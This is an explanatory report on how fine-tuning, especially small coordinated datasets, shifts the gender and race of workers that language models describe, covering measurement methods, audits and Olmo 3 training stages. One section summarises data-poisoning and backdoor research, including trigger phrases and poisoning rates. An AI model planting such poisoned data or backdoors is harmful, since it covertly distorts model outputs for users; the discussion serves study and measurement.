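# Can a small coordinated fine-tuning dataset change the gender and race of the people a language model describes?

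## What does it mean for a dataset to shift a model's demographic output?

A large language model is a program that continues text, and most requests to it leave many details open. For example, "Write a short story about an engineer" does not specify the engineer's gender or race. A request like this, which names a job but leaves gender and race open, is an *occupation prompt*. The model's story usually indicates the engineer's gender, through a name or a pronoun, and sometimes race. The same request in a new conversation may produce a different engineer. The model's *demographic output distribution* for a job is the shares of women, men or racial groups among the characters in a few hundred such stories.

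Further training can change the distribution. The question is how far a *coordinated set* can move it. A coordinated set is a modest number of training examples, written by one author or many, that all push one output in the same direction.

Counting characters by gender is simple. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models for a story opening that included the main character's full name and occupation. They covered 106 occupations and opened 75 separate sessions for each, so that no story could influence the next. They then used software to infer each character's gender from the name.

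### From probabilities to a character

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. As Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary at each step, a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a random draw typically selects the next token. That token joins the text so far, and the cycle repeats. The formula is

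$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

where $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, the sum runs over all tokens, and $\tau$ is the *temperature*, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives a toy case with three possible continuations of "The dog chased". Scores of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car" become probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 "cat" rises to about 0.86, and at temperature 2 it falls to about 0.50. (The paper prints 0.90 and 0.46, which its own formula does not give.)

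The same reasoning applies when the choice is between "she" and "he" instead of the cat and the ball. The gender of a story's main character often depends on one or two early draws, because once the text contains "Maria", "she" becomes very likely for the rest of it. If training raises the probability of "she" at that early point from 45% to 55%, the share of women rises by the same ten points at temperature 1. At temperature 0.2, it rises from 27% to 73%. The same change inside the model can therefore look small or large depending on the temperature, so any comparison has to hold the temperature fixed.

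Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, generated stories at four sampling temperatures between 0.2 and 1.0 and found that higher temperatures lowered the odds of a female character. A normal temperature doesn't guarantee variety, however. Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, left four commercial models at their default settings, and two of them gave the typical occupation the same gender every time.

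A number called the sampling seed fixes the random draws a model makes as it writes, so the same model with the same input text, settings and sampling seed can reproduce the same story. Training also involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, and a separate training seed fixes those. From here on, "seed" means the training seed. Changing it produces a slightly different model from the same data.

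### Where the probabilities come from

The scores depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers released the data and the intermediate models for every stage of training. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a first stage, *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text, using up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The model then trains on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding, and after that on long documents. Most pretraining text comes from the web. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, reports that web pages supplied 85.3% of the corpus behind the first OLMo models, and notes that whatever is overrepresented in such data becomes overrepresented in the output.

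Everything after that is *post-training*. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model trains on requests paired with example answers, and each step makes the example answer a little more probable given the request. *Preference training* uses two answers to the same request, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better one relative to the other. Olmo 3 does this with direct preference optimization (DPO). In *reinforcement learning*, the model generates its own answers, and training makes those that score well more probable. An answer may score well, for instance, because a program verifies that it is correct.

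*Fine-tuning* is further training of a trained model on a smaller dataset, whether by the model's developer or by a customer adapting the model later. A coordinated dataset for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) might contain 500 requests for a story about an engineer, each answered with a story about a woman. One for preference training might contain 500 pairs of equally good stories in which the one about a woman is always marked as preferred.

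Much fine-tuning does not touch the original weights at all. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, freezes each large weight matrix $W_0$ and adds a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The rank $r$ can be very small. A 12,288 by 12,288 matrix, the width used in GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers, but at rank 2 LoRA trains only 49,152. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. Hu and colleagues cut the file that stores a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

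LoRA takes less compute than full fine-tuning, which makes it practical to train on the same data many times with different seeds. It is less certain that the results carry over to full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium instruction datasets when applied to all layers. But the company's supervised experiments measured loss, which is how well the model predicts text. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structure. Two models can predict the training stories equally well and still differ in how they describe people in jobs the stories never mention. A demographic shift under LoRA is therefore decent evidence, but not proof, that full fine-tuning would cause a similar shift.

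### The effect as a difference

A dataset's effect on a model's demographic output can't always be predicted from its contents. Gadhia and colleagues asked the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 for stories about "someone" in one of 15 occupations after each stage of post-training. Compared with the pretrained model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after SFT, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. (Odds are the share of women divided by the share of men, so if the pretrained model had written equal numbers of each, these ratios would correspond to 70%, 73% and 76% women.) Yet the SFT data, about 2.1 million request-and-answer pairs, contained only 7.7% more female than male words, and its mentions of most of the 15 occupations leaned male.

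Part of the first jump may come from the prompts, since the pretrained model cannot follow instructions and received a text to complete instead. Even so, counting words would have been a poor guide. The reliable way to learn what a dataset does is to train with it and without it. For an occupation prompt $q$, the effect is

$$\Delta_q = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left[\,p_q(D + C,\ s) - p_q(D,\ s)\,\right]$$

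Here $C$ is the coordinated set, $D$ is all the other training data, $s$ is a seed, and $S$ is the number of seeds. The term $p_q(D + C, s)$ is the share of women among the characters that the model produces for prompt $q$ after training on both datasets with seed $s$, and $p_q(D, s)$ is the share after the same training without the coordinated set. $\Delta_q$ is the average difference between these shares across seeds. For race, $p_q$ is the share of one racial group, and each group has its own $\Delta_q$.

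In an invented example, models trained with three different seeds produce 30%, 34% and 29% women without the set, and 41%, 38% and 44% with it. The differences are 11, 4 and 15 points, so their mean, $\Delta_q$, is 10 points. Someone who had trained only one pair of models could have reported a shift of 4 or 15 points.

The formula compares two trained models, whereas many experiments compare a model before and after fine-tuning. For instance, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy et al., 2024) defines its main measure as a model's score after fine-tuning minus its score before. That difference includes any effect of the harmless part of the data. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues also fine-tuned on a version of the dataset with no harmful examples, so their design allows the stricter comparison between two trained models.

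Averaging over occupations can hide shifts. If a dataset makes engineers more often female and nurses more often male by the same amount, the mean change in the share of women is zero, although both occupations have moved. The apparent size of a shift also depends on the scale. A rise from 50% to 60% and a rise from 2% to 12% are both ten percentage points, but the odds ratio is 1.5 in the first case and 6.7 in the second. Odds ratios work better near the extremes, where many occupations sit, but percentage points are easier to picture.

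No published study appears to have measured $\Delta_q$ for the case of most interest, in which a current chat model is fine-tuned on a small coordinated dataset over repeated training runs and tested on open occupation prompts. The existing evidence comes from related experiments, which differ from this case in ways that need to be stated explicitly.

### Triggers, numbers and rates

Much of the relevant research concerns *data poisoning*, in which someone adds or alters training examples to make a model behave as they want. A large part of it is about backdoors, where the unwanted behaviour appears only if the prompt contains a particular trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models to produce gibberish, or to switch from English to German, after a trigger phrase. They also checked the output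 without the phrase, because a good backdoor does not change the model's behaviour when the trigger is absent.

A *triggered shift* in demographics would work the same way. The model would describe engineers as women when the prompt contains some code word, while $\Delta_q$ for the plain prompt would stay near zero. An *untriggered shift*, the main concern here, shows up on ordinary prompts. It may be harder to produce because the new examples have to overcome what the model learned about engineers in pretraining, whereas a rare code word has few earlier associations. Success with a backdoor is therefore weak evidence of how many examples an untriggered shift would need.

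One experiment by Bowen and colleagues comes closer. They mixed answers hostile to Joe Biden into a dataset of book passages, then asked the model new questions about Biden without using a code word. However, they measured political slant rather than the gender or race of an invented person.

Their datasets also show why the size of a coordinated set should be given as both a number of examples and a share of the whole dataset. Each dataset held 5,000 examples, and the *poisoning rate*, the share of examples that were poisoned, ranged from 0 to 2%, or 0 to 100 examples. Because the total was fixed, the number and rate rose together, so the design cannot separate their effects. A hundred examples would be 2% of that dataset but only about 0.005% of the 2.1 million pairs in Olmo 3's SFT data.

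Souly and colleagues did separate the number of poisoned documents from their rate. They put the same 250 poisoned documents into the pretraining data of models of different sizes, which made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The Bowen experiments measure rates by examples instead of tokens, so the two kinds of rate are harder to compare if the poisoned texts are unusually long or short. "A small dataset" can mean a small number of poisoned texts, a small rate or both, and a claim about one does not automatically apply to the other.

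### The same examples, different motives

The definition of $\Delta_q$ does not refer to intent. Five hundred stories about female engineers change the weights in the same way whether a saboteur, an inattentive contractor or a fairness team wrote them. Bowen and colleagues describe two scenarios with an attacker and one accidental case, in which a company wants a politically balanced model for editing news but, through imperfect curation, trains it on articles that favor one side.

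A third possibility is that a correction overshoots. Chen and colleagues suspect that this caused the surplus of women in the stories they collected. They cite GPT-2 XL, a model that predates heavy post-training, which wrote male protagonists in 82% of stories. The comparison is suggestive at best, since GPT-2 XL also differs from its successors in size and pretraining data. The stage-by-stage results from Olmo 3 are better evidence that post-training can raise the share of women, but they do not show whether anyone intended the increase.

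Motive still affects what the examples look like. An attacker has a reason to make them inconspicuous, while a fairness team can document its dataset and measure the result. A careless curator may not know that the examples form a coordinated set.

### Compared with what?

The shares matter partly because stories and pictures shape ideas about who does which job. Van der Linden and colleagues cite research in which people who do not see themselves represented in a profession are less likely to imagine a career in it. They also point out that overrepresentation can mislead, as when Google's Gemini produced images of people of color as Nazi soldiers. A more practical worry is that designers and researchers now use generated people as data. A product team that asks a model for 200 imaginary nurses and receives 200 women will design for women without anyone having decided to.

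$\Delta_q$ measures how far the output moved. Calling that movement an improvement or a harm requires a reference point, and choosing any of the usual ones involves a judgement.

Parity means equal shares. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) counts an occupation as equal only when 12 of its 24 stories are about women and 12 are about men. Even a model equally likely to write each story about a woman or a man would meet this standard in only about 16% of occupations. Parity also sets the same target for nursing and carpentry, regardless of the makeup of each workforce.

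Labour statistics describe one country's workforce in one year, including the effects of past discrimination. Their categories also match some occupations poorly. Gadhia and colleagues had to compare "entrepreneur" with the US category "Managers, all other", and they call the figures a reference point, not a target. Chen and colleagues also use people's ratings of how male or female a job seems. Across their 106 occupations, the median job is 47.3% male in the labour data and 56.5% male in the ratings.

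The remaining baseline is the model's own output before fine-tuning, which is useful for finding out what a new dataset changed. But web text and the developer's post-training choices have already shaped that output, and treating it as normal makes every later correction look like a distortion.

For engineers, gender parity and the labour statistics are far apart. Van der Linden and colleagues report that women make up 15% of US engineers but 78% of the engineers Gemini 2.5 generated. A coordinated dataset that lowered Gemini's share of women to 50% would bring it to parity and closer to the labour statistics. Lowering it another 35 points would match the labour statistics but leave the output 35 points below parity.

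## How is the gender or race of generated workers measured, and what do current models produce?

To measure what share of the workers a model describes are women, a researcher has to choose the occupations, write a prompt, set the temperature and the number of samples, label each character's gender, and choose a baseline. Several of these choices can change the result by ten percentage points or more, so an experiment on a coordinated fine-tuning dataset has to keep them all fixed.

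### Jobs and prompts

Chen and colleagues built their list of 106 occupations by matching US labour statistics to a 2003 study in which people rated how male or female each job seemed. Gadhia and colleagues chose their 15 occupations partly by looking at the base model's output. One group consists of jobs that men mostly hold in the United States but that the base model gave mostly to women, so an average over the 15 may overstate how much the model overrepresents women. They acknowledge this, and add that the base model overrepresented women in nearly all of the 84 jobs they had considered. Fixing the list of jobs before seeing any output would avoid this problem when testing a coordinated set.

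The prompts also differ. Chen and colleagues asked for a story opening. Van der Linden and colleagues asked for a profile of, for example, a nurse in the United States, in a form with seven fields, including gender and ethnicity. Gadhia and colleagues asked for a narrative of up to 300 words about someone who either had or had not attended university. A university education doubled the odds that the character was female (odds ratio 2.03).

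In *When LLMs Imagine People*, Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) asked for 20 "diverse" user profiles in a single reply. This is a reasonable way to study brainstorming, but the resulting shares don't estimate what a user gets when asking for one engineer. The word "diverse" encourages balance, and a model writing the twentieth profile can take the first nineteen into account.

Adding a single sentence to the prompt can change the result. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for film scripts, podcasts and other media about a person in a given role. When they added a request for balanced representation across genders, seven of the eight overshot towards women. Chat products often place hidden instructions before the user's message, so a change to those instructions between two measurements could easily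 be mistaken for an effect of training.

### Sampling

For a share $p$ estimated from $n$ independent outputs, the 95% margin of error is about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), an audit of image generators, used 100 pictures per occupation, so its margin is 9.8 points around a share of 50%. At the same share, the margin is 11.3 points for the 75 stories per occupation that Chen and colleagues collected from each model, and 1 point for the 10,000 profiles that van der Linden and colleagues collected from most of their models.

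The margin of error for a difference between two models is about 1.4 times as wide as the margin for one model. When both models' shares are near 50%, measuring the difference to within 5 points takes about 770 stories per occupation from each model. This margin covers only the randomness of sampling from two finished models, and variation between training seeds adds to it.

Small samples can produce striking contrasts by chance. *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026) reports on 360 stories from GPT-3.5, an old model, with ten stories for each of nine professions in each of four countries. Six of the ten civil engineers in the German condition were women, compared with none of the ten in the Indian condition. But the 95% intervals overlap, running from 26% to 88% for the German condition and from 0% to 31% for the Indian one. This was also the sharpest contrast among the nine professions, and comparing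 that many makes it more likely that at least one will show a sharp contrast by chance.

Temperature also has a large effect. Estimates from Gadhia and colleagues imply that raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 multiplies the odds of a female character by about 0.4, which would lower the share of women generated for a job from 60% to 37%. According to Cao and colleagues, the GPT-5 models accept only a temperature of 1, so researchers cannot always choose the setting.

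### Labelling the characters

Gender is easy to label when the model fills in a form with a gender field, but the field also forces the model to make a choice that a story could leave open. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) cites earlier work in which leading models often avoided giving a gender to the subject of an ambiguous story.

Names work well for measuring gender in stories. Chen and colleagues labelled 3,000 stories by hand and found that their name software was 98.77% accurate. They dropped the few names it rated almost exactly neutral. Counting pronouns is less reliable, because "she" may refer to a minor character and a first-person story may contain no gendered pronouns. Gadhia and colleagues generated stories with a stated gender, and 15.9% of them had no gendered pronouns.

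They therefore used a second language model to label each story "male", "female" or "none". They tested this labeller on the 9,600 stories whose prompts had stated the character's gender. Its label matched the stated gender for 90.5% of them, was "none" for 4.0% and was the other gender for 5.5%. Some of that 5.5% may be stories in which the storytelling model didn't follow its prompt, so the labeller may be slightly more accurate than this.

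Most of the difficulty is in deciding whether a text reveals a gender at all. Two people who labelled 160 texts for Kazemi and colleagues agreed on 83.1% of them, but the automatic labeller matched them on 69 of the 71 texts where both settled on a gender. *ProText* (2026) reports that automatic labelling did especially badly on texts that never reveal the main character's gender, because these texts often introduce a second character who has pronouns.

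The way a study counts ungendered characters can raise the measured share of women even when the number of women stays the same. Suppose a model writes 40 women, 40 men and 20 characters of no stated gender, and after fine-tuning it writes 40 women, 20 men and 40 ungendered characters. Gadhia and colleagues drop ungendered characters, so they would report a rise from 50% to 67% women. Kazemi and colleagues score them halfway between male and female, so they would report a rise from 50% to 60%. Publishing all the counts avoids this problem and leaves room for nonbinary characters. The audits by Chen, van der Linden and Gadhia and their colleagues leave out nonbinary characters, partly because US labour figures have only two categories.

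### Comparing the shares

Chen and colleagues summarise each model by its average deviation in male share:

$$\text{deviation} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(m_i - b_i\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of occupations, $m_i$ is the share of men among the model's characters in occupation $i$, and $b_i$ is the share of men in that occupation in the benchmark, such as the US workforce. A negative value means that the model produces a lower share of men, on average, than the benchmark, though deviations in opposite directions cancel out.

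A benchmark can mislead when its categories don't fit the job being measured. For "cleaner", *Newer Is Not Fairer* uses a benchmark of 46% women, the average of two US categories. Women make up about 29% of janitors and building cleaners and about 89% of maids and housekeepers, so a model could match either group almost exactly and still seem far from the benchmark.

Good replacements for the US figures are scarce. Kazemi and colleagues surveyed 695 people in four countries about who usually fills each role. The American answers had a correlation of 0.95 with US labour statistics. In India the correlation was 0.89 for five formal jobs, such as doctor and engineer, but only 0.42 across all 12 occupations. Kazemi and colleagues note that official surveys undercount women in informal work.

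Gadhia and colleagues use odds ratios, but the same odds ratio can change the share of women by different amounts, depending on the job's starting share. If 60% of a job's characters are women, the odds are 1.5. An odds ratio of 2.31 raises them to 3.47, which is 78% women, an increase of 18 percentage points. If only 5% are women, the same ratio raises the odds from 0.053 to 0.122, which is about 11% women, an increase of 6 points.

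Labelling errors distort both measures. If the labeller gives the wrong gender to a share $e$ of women and the same share of men, a true share $p$ reads as

$$p_{\text{read}} = e + (1 - 2e)\,p$$

With $e$ at 5.5%, every measured change is 0.89 times the true change, so a 5-point change is measured as about 4.5 points. That is tolerable, but the error distorts odds ratios more, especially when proportions are near 0% or 100%. The table shows the effect on a true odds ratio of 2.31.

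| True share of women | Share as labelled | Odds ratio as labelled |
|---|---|---|
| 5% → 11% | 10% → 15% | 1.6 |
| 30% → 50% | 32% → 50% | 2.1 |
| 60% → 78% | 59% → 75% | 2.0 |
| 90% → 95% | 86% → 90% | 1.6 |

The 5-point change would shrink in this way even if the labeller misread women and men at different rates. If it misreads a share $a$ of women and a share $b$ of men, any change is multiplied by $1 - a - b$. Half of the stories in the check on Olmo 3 were about women, so $a$ and $b$ add up to about 11% however the errors are split between women and men, and the factor is still 0.89. Unequal error rates would mainly distort the measured share of women, not the change in it.

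An error rate that differs between the two models is a bigger problem, because it can look like a change in the characters. Suppose 20% of the characters are women both before and after fine-tuning, but fine-tuning makes the stories easier to label and the error rate falls from 5.5% to 3%. The measured share of women then drops from 23.3% to 21.8%. Hand-checking stories from both models would catch this.

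### Coreference tests and pronoun probabilities

Older tests of gender bias do not use stories. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced WinoBias, a set of sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." A program has to work out whom the pronoun refers to. Programs of that time scored an average of 21.1 points higher on a standard accuracy measure when the answer fitted the stereotype than when it did not. Winogender is a similar set of sentences.

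These tests supply the pronoun, so they cannot show which gender the model would have chosen. They also measure a gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences, and that gap might not change if fine-tuning made characters in every job female more often.

One way to measure gender is to give the model a fragment such as "The engineer said that" and compare the probabilities it assigns to "he" and "she" as the next word. This method has no sampling noise, needs no labeller, and can detect changes too small to visibly alter the output. However, it tests only one point in one phrase, and in a story the character's name has often established their gender before any pronoun appears.

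In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) examined whether short bias tests predict bias in the longer text that models write. They ran a WinoBias task and a next-word task on seven models, then had the same models write bedtime stories, user personas and exercises for English learners about people in 40 occupations. Among the three Llama 2 models, the middle-sized one looked least biased on every short test. It was least biased in two of nine comparisons on generated text, while a model picked at random would be least biased in three on average. Results from the three kinds of generated text were also inconsistent with one another.

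Seven old models from two families are limited evidence, but *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (Jin, Kang et al., 2025) also reports inconsistent results after turning a multiple-choice bias test into story prompts. For a coordinated fine-tuning set, the short tests are best used to supplement generated stories. A change in pronoun probabilities shows that the set affected the model, but only generated stories can show whether the engineers described to users would differ in gender or race.

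### What the audits found about gender

Chen and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and found that women made up a far larger share of the generated characters than of the US workforce. At least 80% of the characters were female in 35 of the 106 occupations, while at least 80% were male in only 5. Every model's male share was below the labour statistics on average, by between 14 percentage points for the smallest Gemma 2 model and 29 for Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B. The gap for GPT-4o was 19 points.

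In the audit by van der Linden and colleagues, GPT-4 gave more than 90% of the profiles the same gender in 31 of the 41 occupations, even though it varied gender within a job more than DeepSeek and Mistral did. Across all four models, the favoured gender was usually the majority in the real workforce, but it was the minority in 27 of the 164 combinations of job and model, and 20 of those 27 favoured women. For example, women make up 23% of US chefs but 59% to 100% of the chefs generated, depending on the model.

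Two summaries of women's overall representation conflict. Averaged across the occupations, women were modestly overrepresented, but a curve fitted to all four models together puts them 6.1 percentage points below their share of the workforce at the median occupation. Fitted to one model at a time, the same method gives +10.7 points for GPT-4, +9.1 for DeepSeek, +6.9 for Mistral and -7.6 for Gemini. Gemini also had the most reversals. For example, it made 85% of software developers female, compared with 20% in the workforce. When most jobs are close to 0% or 100% female, a smooth curve is a poor guide to the middle, so the job-by-job shares are safer to use.

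Such extreme shares also make training effects hard to see. If 99.9% of a model's nurses are women, an odds ratio of 2.31 in favour of men lowers the share to 99.8%, a change too small to detect in a few hundred stories. In a job where 60% of the workers are women, the same odds ratio would lower the share to 39%. A coordinated set could therefore seem to have almost no effect in one job and a large effect in another, even if it changed the model by the same amount in both. Pronoun probabilities are useful for telling these cases apart.

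Newer audits give mixed results. Kazemi and colleagues tested models ranging from Llama 3 8B to GPT-5.1 on 12 occupations and 10 domestic activities, in English and four other languages. When they asked five general-purpose models directly who usually does each role, the answers averaged 44% male, compared with 66% in the media the same models generated. Engineers were about 76% male across all eight models, whereas 78% of Gemini 2.5's engineers in the van der Linden audit were women.

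Language explains some of the difference. The generated characters were 84% male in Hindi and 72% in Yoruba, but 51% in English. The paper gives the same 51.3% for American, Indian, Kenyan and Nigerian characters in English, which looks more like one pooled figure than four measurements. This audit also differs from the others in its domestic activities, its wording and the half-weight it gives ungendered characters. The female surplus may be largely specific to English-language stories and profiles, and assuming it in any other setting would be risky.

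One result weakly suggests that fine-tuning data may affect the gender of generated characters. UlizaLlama3, a Swahili model fine-tuned on conversations dominated by pregnant women and new mothers, was the only model tested whose generated characters were more female than its direct answers. The difference was at the edge of statistical significance, and there is no otherwise identical model without those conversations to compare it with.

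Cao and colleagues compared 12 models, including GPT-3.5, the GPT-5 family and several from Mistral, using 10,000 profiles for each. Newer and larger models were not consistently less stereotyped, and some associations weakened in one release and returned in a later one. Findings about GPT-4o therefore may not hold for its successors, and none of the text audits described here covers a model released after April 2026.

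Image generators, by contrast, tend to depict workers as men. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), Midjourney drew a woman for 11 of 67 occupations. The models in *Newer Is Not Fairer* depicted between 1% and 18% of scientists as women, compared with 48% in the US workforce.

### Race

Of the three main text audits, only van der Linden and colleagues' covers race. Averaged over occupations and models, White workers were underrepresented by 31 percentage points relative to the labour statistics and Black workers by 9, while Hispanic workers were overrepresented by 17 and Asian workers by 12.

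Part of the White shortfall is probably an artefact of how the categories work. US statistics treat Hispanic origin separately from race, so a person can count as both White and Hispanic, and the shares add up to more than 100%. The models could also give several labels but did so in fewer than 1% of profiles. A cook whom the statistics count as both White and Hispanic is labelled only Hispanic in the model's output, which lowers the White share. The four differences add up to -11 points, whereas they would roughly cancel out if neither set of shares involved double counting.

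The 9-point shortfall of Black workers is harder to explain this way, and it is large relative to their small real share. They are almost absent from many occupations, and in GPT-4's profiles they appear mainly in a few jobs such as security guard and bus driver. Some results are too extreme for any counting problem to explain. The share of Mistral's biologists who were Asian was 87 points above the real share, and 99.9% of Gemini's housekeepers were Hispanic.

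Gemini was otherwise the most varied model for race. In its typical occupation, the largest group made up 62% of profiles, compared with 79% for GPT-4, 86% for Mistral and 97% for DeepSeek. A coordinated dataset that pushed towards one racial group would therefore start from very different baselines across models. All these figures come from a form that asks for ethnicity. An ordinary story may never mention it, so the figures may be a poor guide to how often readers would notice a character's race.

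### Level and ordering

A model's characters can change in *level*, the overall share of women, and in *ordering*, the ranking of jobs from most female to most male. Lum and colleagues measure the two separately. Their "skew" is the share of men minus the share of women, averaged across occupations. Their "stereotype" score is the share of characters whose gender matches the job's stereotype minus the share whose gender goes against it, also averaged across occupations.

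Chen and colleagues found that models generated a high share of women overall but still ranked occupations by gender in a conventional order. For example, a model can make most of its lawyers women and still make a larger share of its nurses women. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of occupation pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation. The models' rankings had a tau of 0.34 to 0.66 with the labour statistics and 0.46 to 0.74 with people's ratings of the jobs. A tau of 0.74 means that about 87% of pairs are in the same order.

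All ten models matched the ratings better than the labour figures, by 0.03 to 0.12, and Chen and colleagues conclude that models reflect perceptions more than the actual workforce. The gap is small enough to have other explanations. For instance, "writer" and "author" have separate ratings but share one labour figure, which may lower the score for matching the labour figures. Both scores are clearly positive for every model, which is a firmer result.

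Some metrics capture only the overall gender balance or only how gender varies by job. Cao and colleagues use Cramér's V, which runs from 0, when gender and occupation are unrelated, to 1, when they are as closely related as possible. A model that described 80% of the people in every job as women would score 0. The average deviation in male share has the opposite weakness, since it can stay the same when jobs swap male shares.

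The ordering of jobs can change. Without added instructions, GPT-5.1's characters had a correlation of 0.45 with the survey answers that Kazemi and colleagues collected. When the prompt asked for balanced gender representation, the correlation fell to -0.22. So a request about the level can also scramble the ordering, though this is no evidence that fine-tuning would do the same. An experiment on a coordinated set about female engineers should report both the level and the ordering, because a rise confined to engineers changes the ordering, while an equal rise in every job changes only the level.

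### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Gadhia and colleagues report three steadily increasing odds ratios for Olmo 3, but the evidence for the later increases is weaker than for the first.

| Training stage | Odds ratio against the base model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 |

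All three intervals lie well above 1, so the post-trained models clearly described more workers as women than the base model did. The intervals overlap heavily, though. Preference training multiplied the odds by about 1.2 and reinforcement learning by about 1.1, and either increase could be noise. Most of the change had appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning, but the prompt also changed at that stage, from text for the model to complete to an instruction.

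The odds of a female character varied far more between jobs than between training stages. They were 8.2 times as high for secretaries as for artists, and 0.006 times as high for carpenters as for artists. If 90% of the base model's artists were women, about 5% of its carpenters would be, and the full effect of post-training would raise that to only about 14%.

The regression assumes that a training stage multiplies the odds of a female character by the same amount in every job, so it cannot test whether post-training changed how jobs rank by those odds. The separate shares for each job are more informative, and they show that heavily male trades are still the least likely to have female characters.

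### Why word counts do not explain the shift

The supervised fine-tuning data is the obvious place to look for a cause, but its gendered words are close to evenly split. Gadhia and colleagues counted 2,412,130 female words and 2,239,724 male ones, which is the 7.7% surplus and makes 52% of the gendered words female. It is hard to see how that could more than double the odds of a female character in a model that already overrepresented women relative to the workforce in nearly every job.

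The words are also a poor match for the behaviour, since the lists include "mother", "queen" and "miss", which rarely describe people at work. And a model that copied the mostly male mentions of the 15 occupations would have been unlikely to describe more women.

This rules out the simplest explanation, but the fine-tuning data could still be the cause. Gadhia and colleagues found the gender attached to each occupation by classifying the users' messages, not the answers the model learns to produce. If those answers contained a few thousand stories about female engineers and scientists, this part of the analysis would have missed them. They also did not examine the preference data, where the total number of women matters less than whether the preferred answers contain more women than the rejected ones.

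A few thousand stories in a model's training data may be enough to shape the stories it writes. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models using simple prompts such as "Write a story". Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Mara", "keeper" and "lighthouse". Hamilton and Mimno could search the training data of one model, a version of Olmo 3, and found that only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in its post-training data (under 4%) contained any of the 11 words. The share was higher in later stages of training, rising from 3.0% of the stories used for supervised fine-tuning to 8.0% for preference training and 10.9% for reinforcement learning.

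Hamilton and Mimno suspect that a small number of stories had a disproportionate influence, perhaps because training steered the model away from the copyrighted characters and adult content in many of the others. They did not retrain the model without the lighthouse stories, so this remains a hypothesis. If it is right, how often a pattern appears in the data can be a very bad guide to how often it appears in the output, which is also the puzzle in the gender results.

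Their results also suggest that the gender balance could shift simply because a few names become more or less common. "Elias" appeared in 26.5% of the stories, "Mara" in 16.7% and "Elara" in 13.1%. Because the stories reuse so few names, a training stage that made "Elara" more common and "Elias" less common would raise the share of women by several points across all jobs, even if the model's associations between gender and occupation stayed the same. Comparing the most common names before and after fine-tuning would show whether a measured shift has this cause.

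## How can the effect of a dataset be told apart from chance and from other training?

Suppose 60% of the engineers a model describes are women before fine-tuning on a coordinated dataset, and 65% are women afterwards. The dataset could have caused the rise, but so could several other things, and each needs its own control to rule it out.

| Rival explanation | How it produces a difference | Control |
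|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Each share comes from a limited number of random stories | More stories from each model |
| The training seed | The same data gives a slightly different model each time | Several training runs per dataset |
| Fine-tuning of any kind | Further training changes a model whatever the data contains | A model fine-tuned on data without the push |
| Prompt wording | Small changes in a request change the answers | The same prompts for every model, in several wordings |
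| Decoding settings | Temperature and similar settings change the shares | The same settings for every model, and a repeat at a second temperature |
| Labelling error | The labeller misreads the two models' stories at different rates | Hand-checking stories from every model without knowing which model wrote them |
| Testing many occupations | Among 100 jobs, a few will seem to move by chance | One main outcome chosen in advance, and a correction for the rest |

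### Prompts, settings and labels

Even spelling mistakes in a prompt can change a bias score. In *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026) added mistakes typical of English learners to WinoBias sentences. With errors in about 30% of the words, the accuracy gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences widened by 3 to 6 points in all five models they tested.

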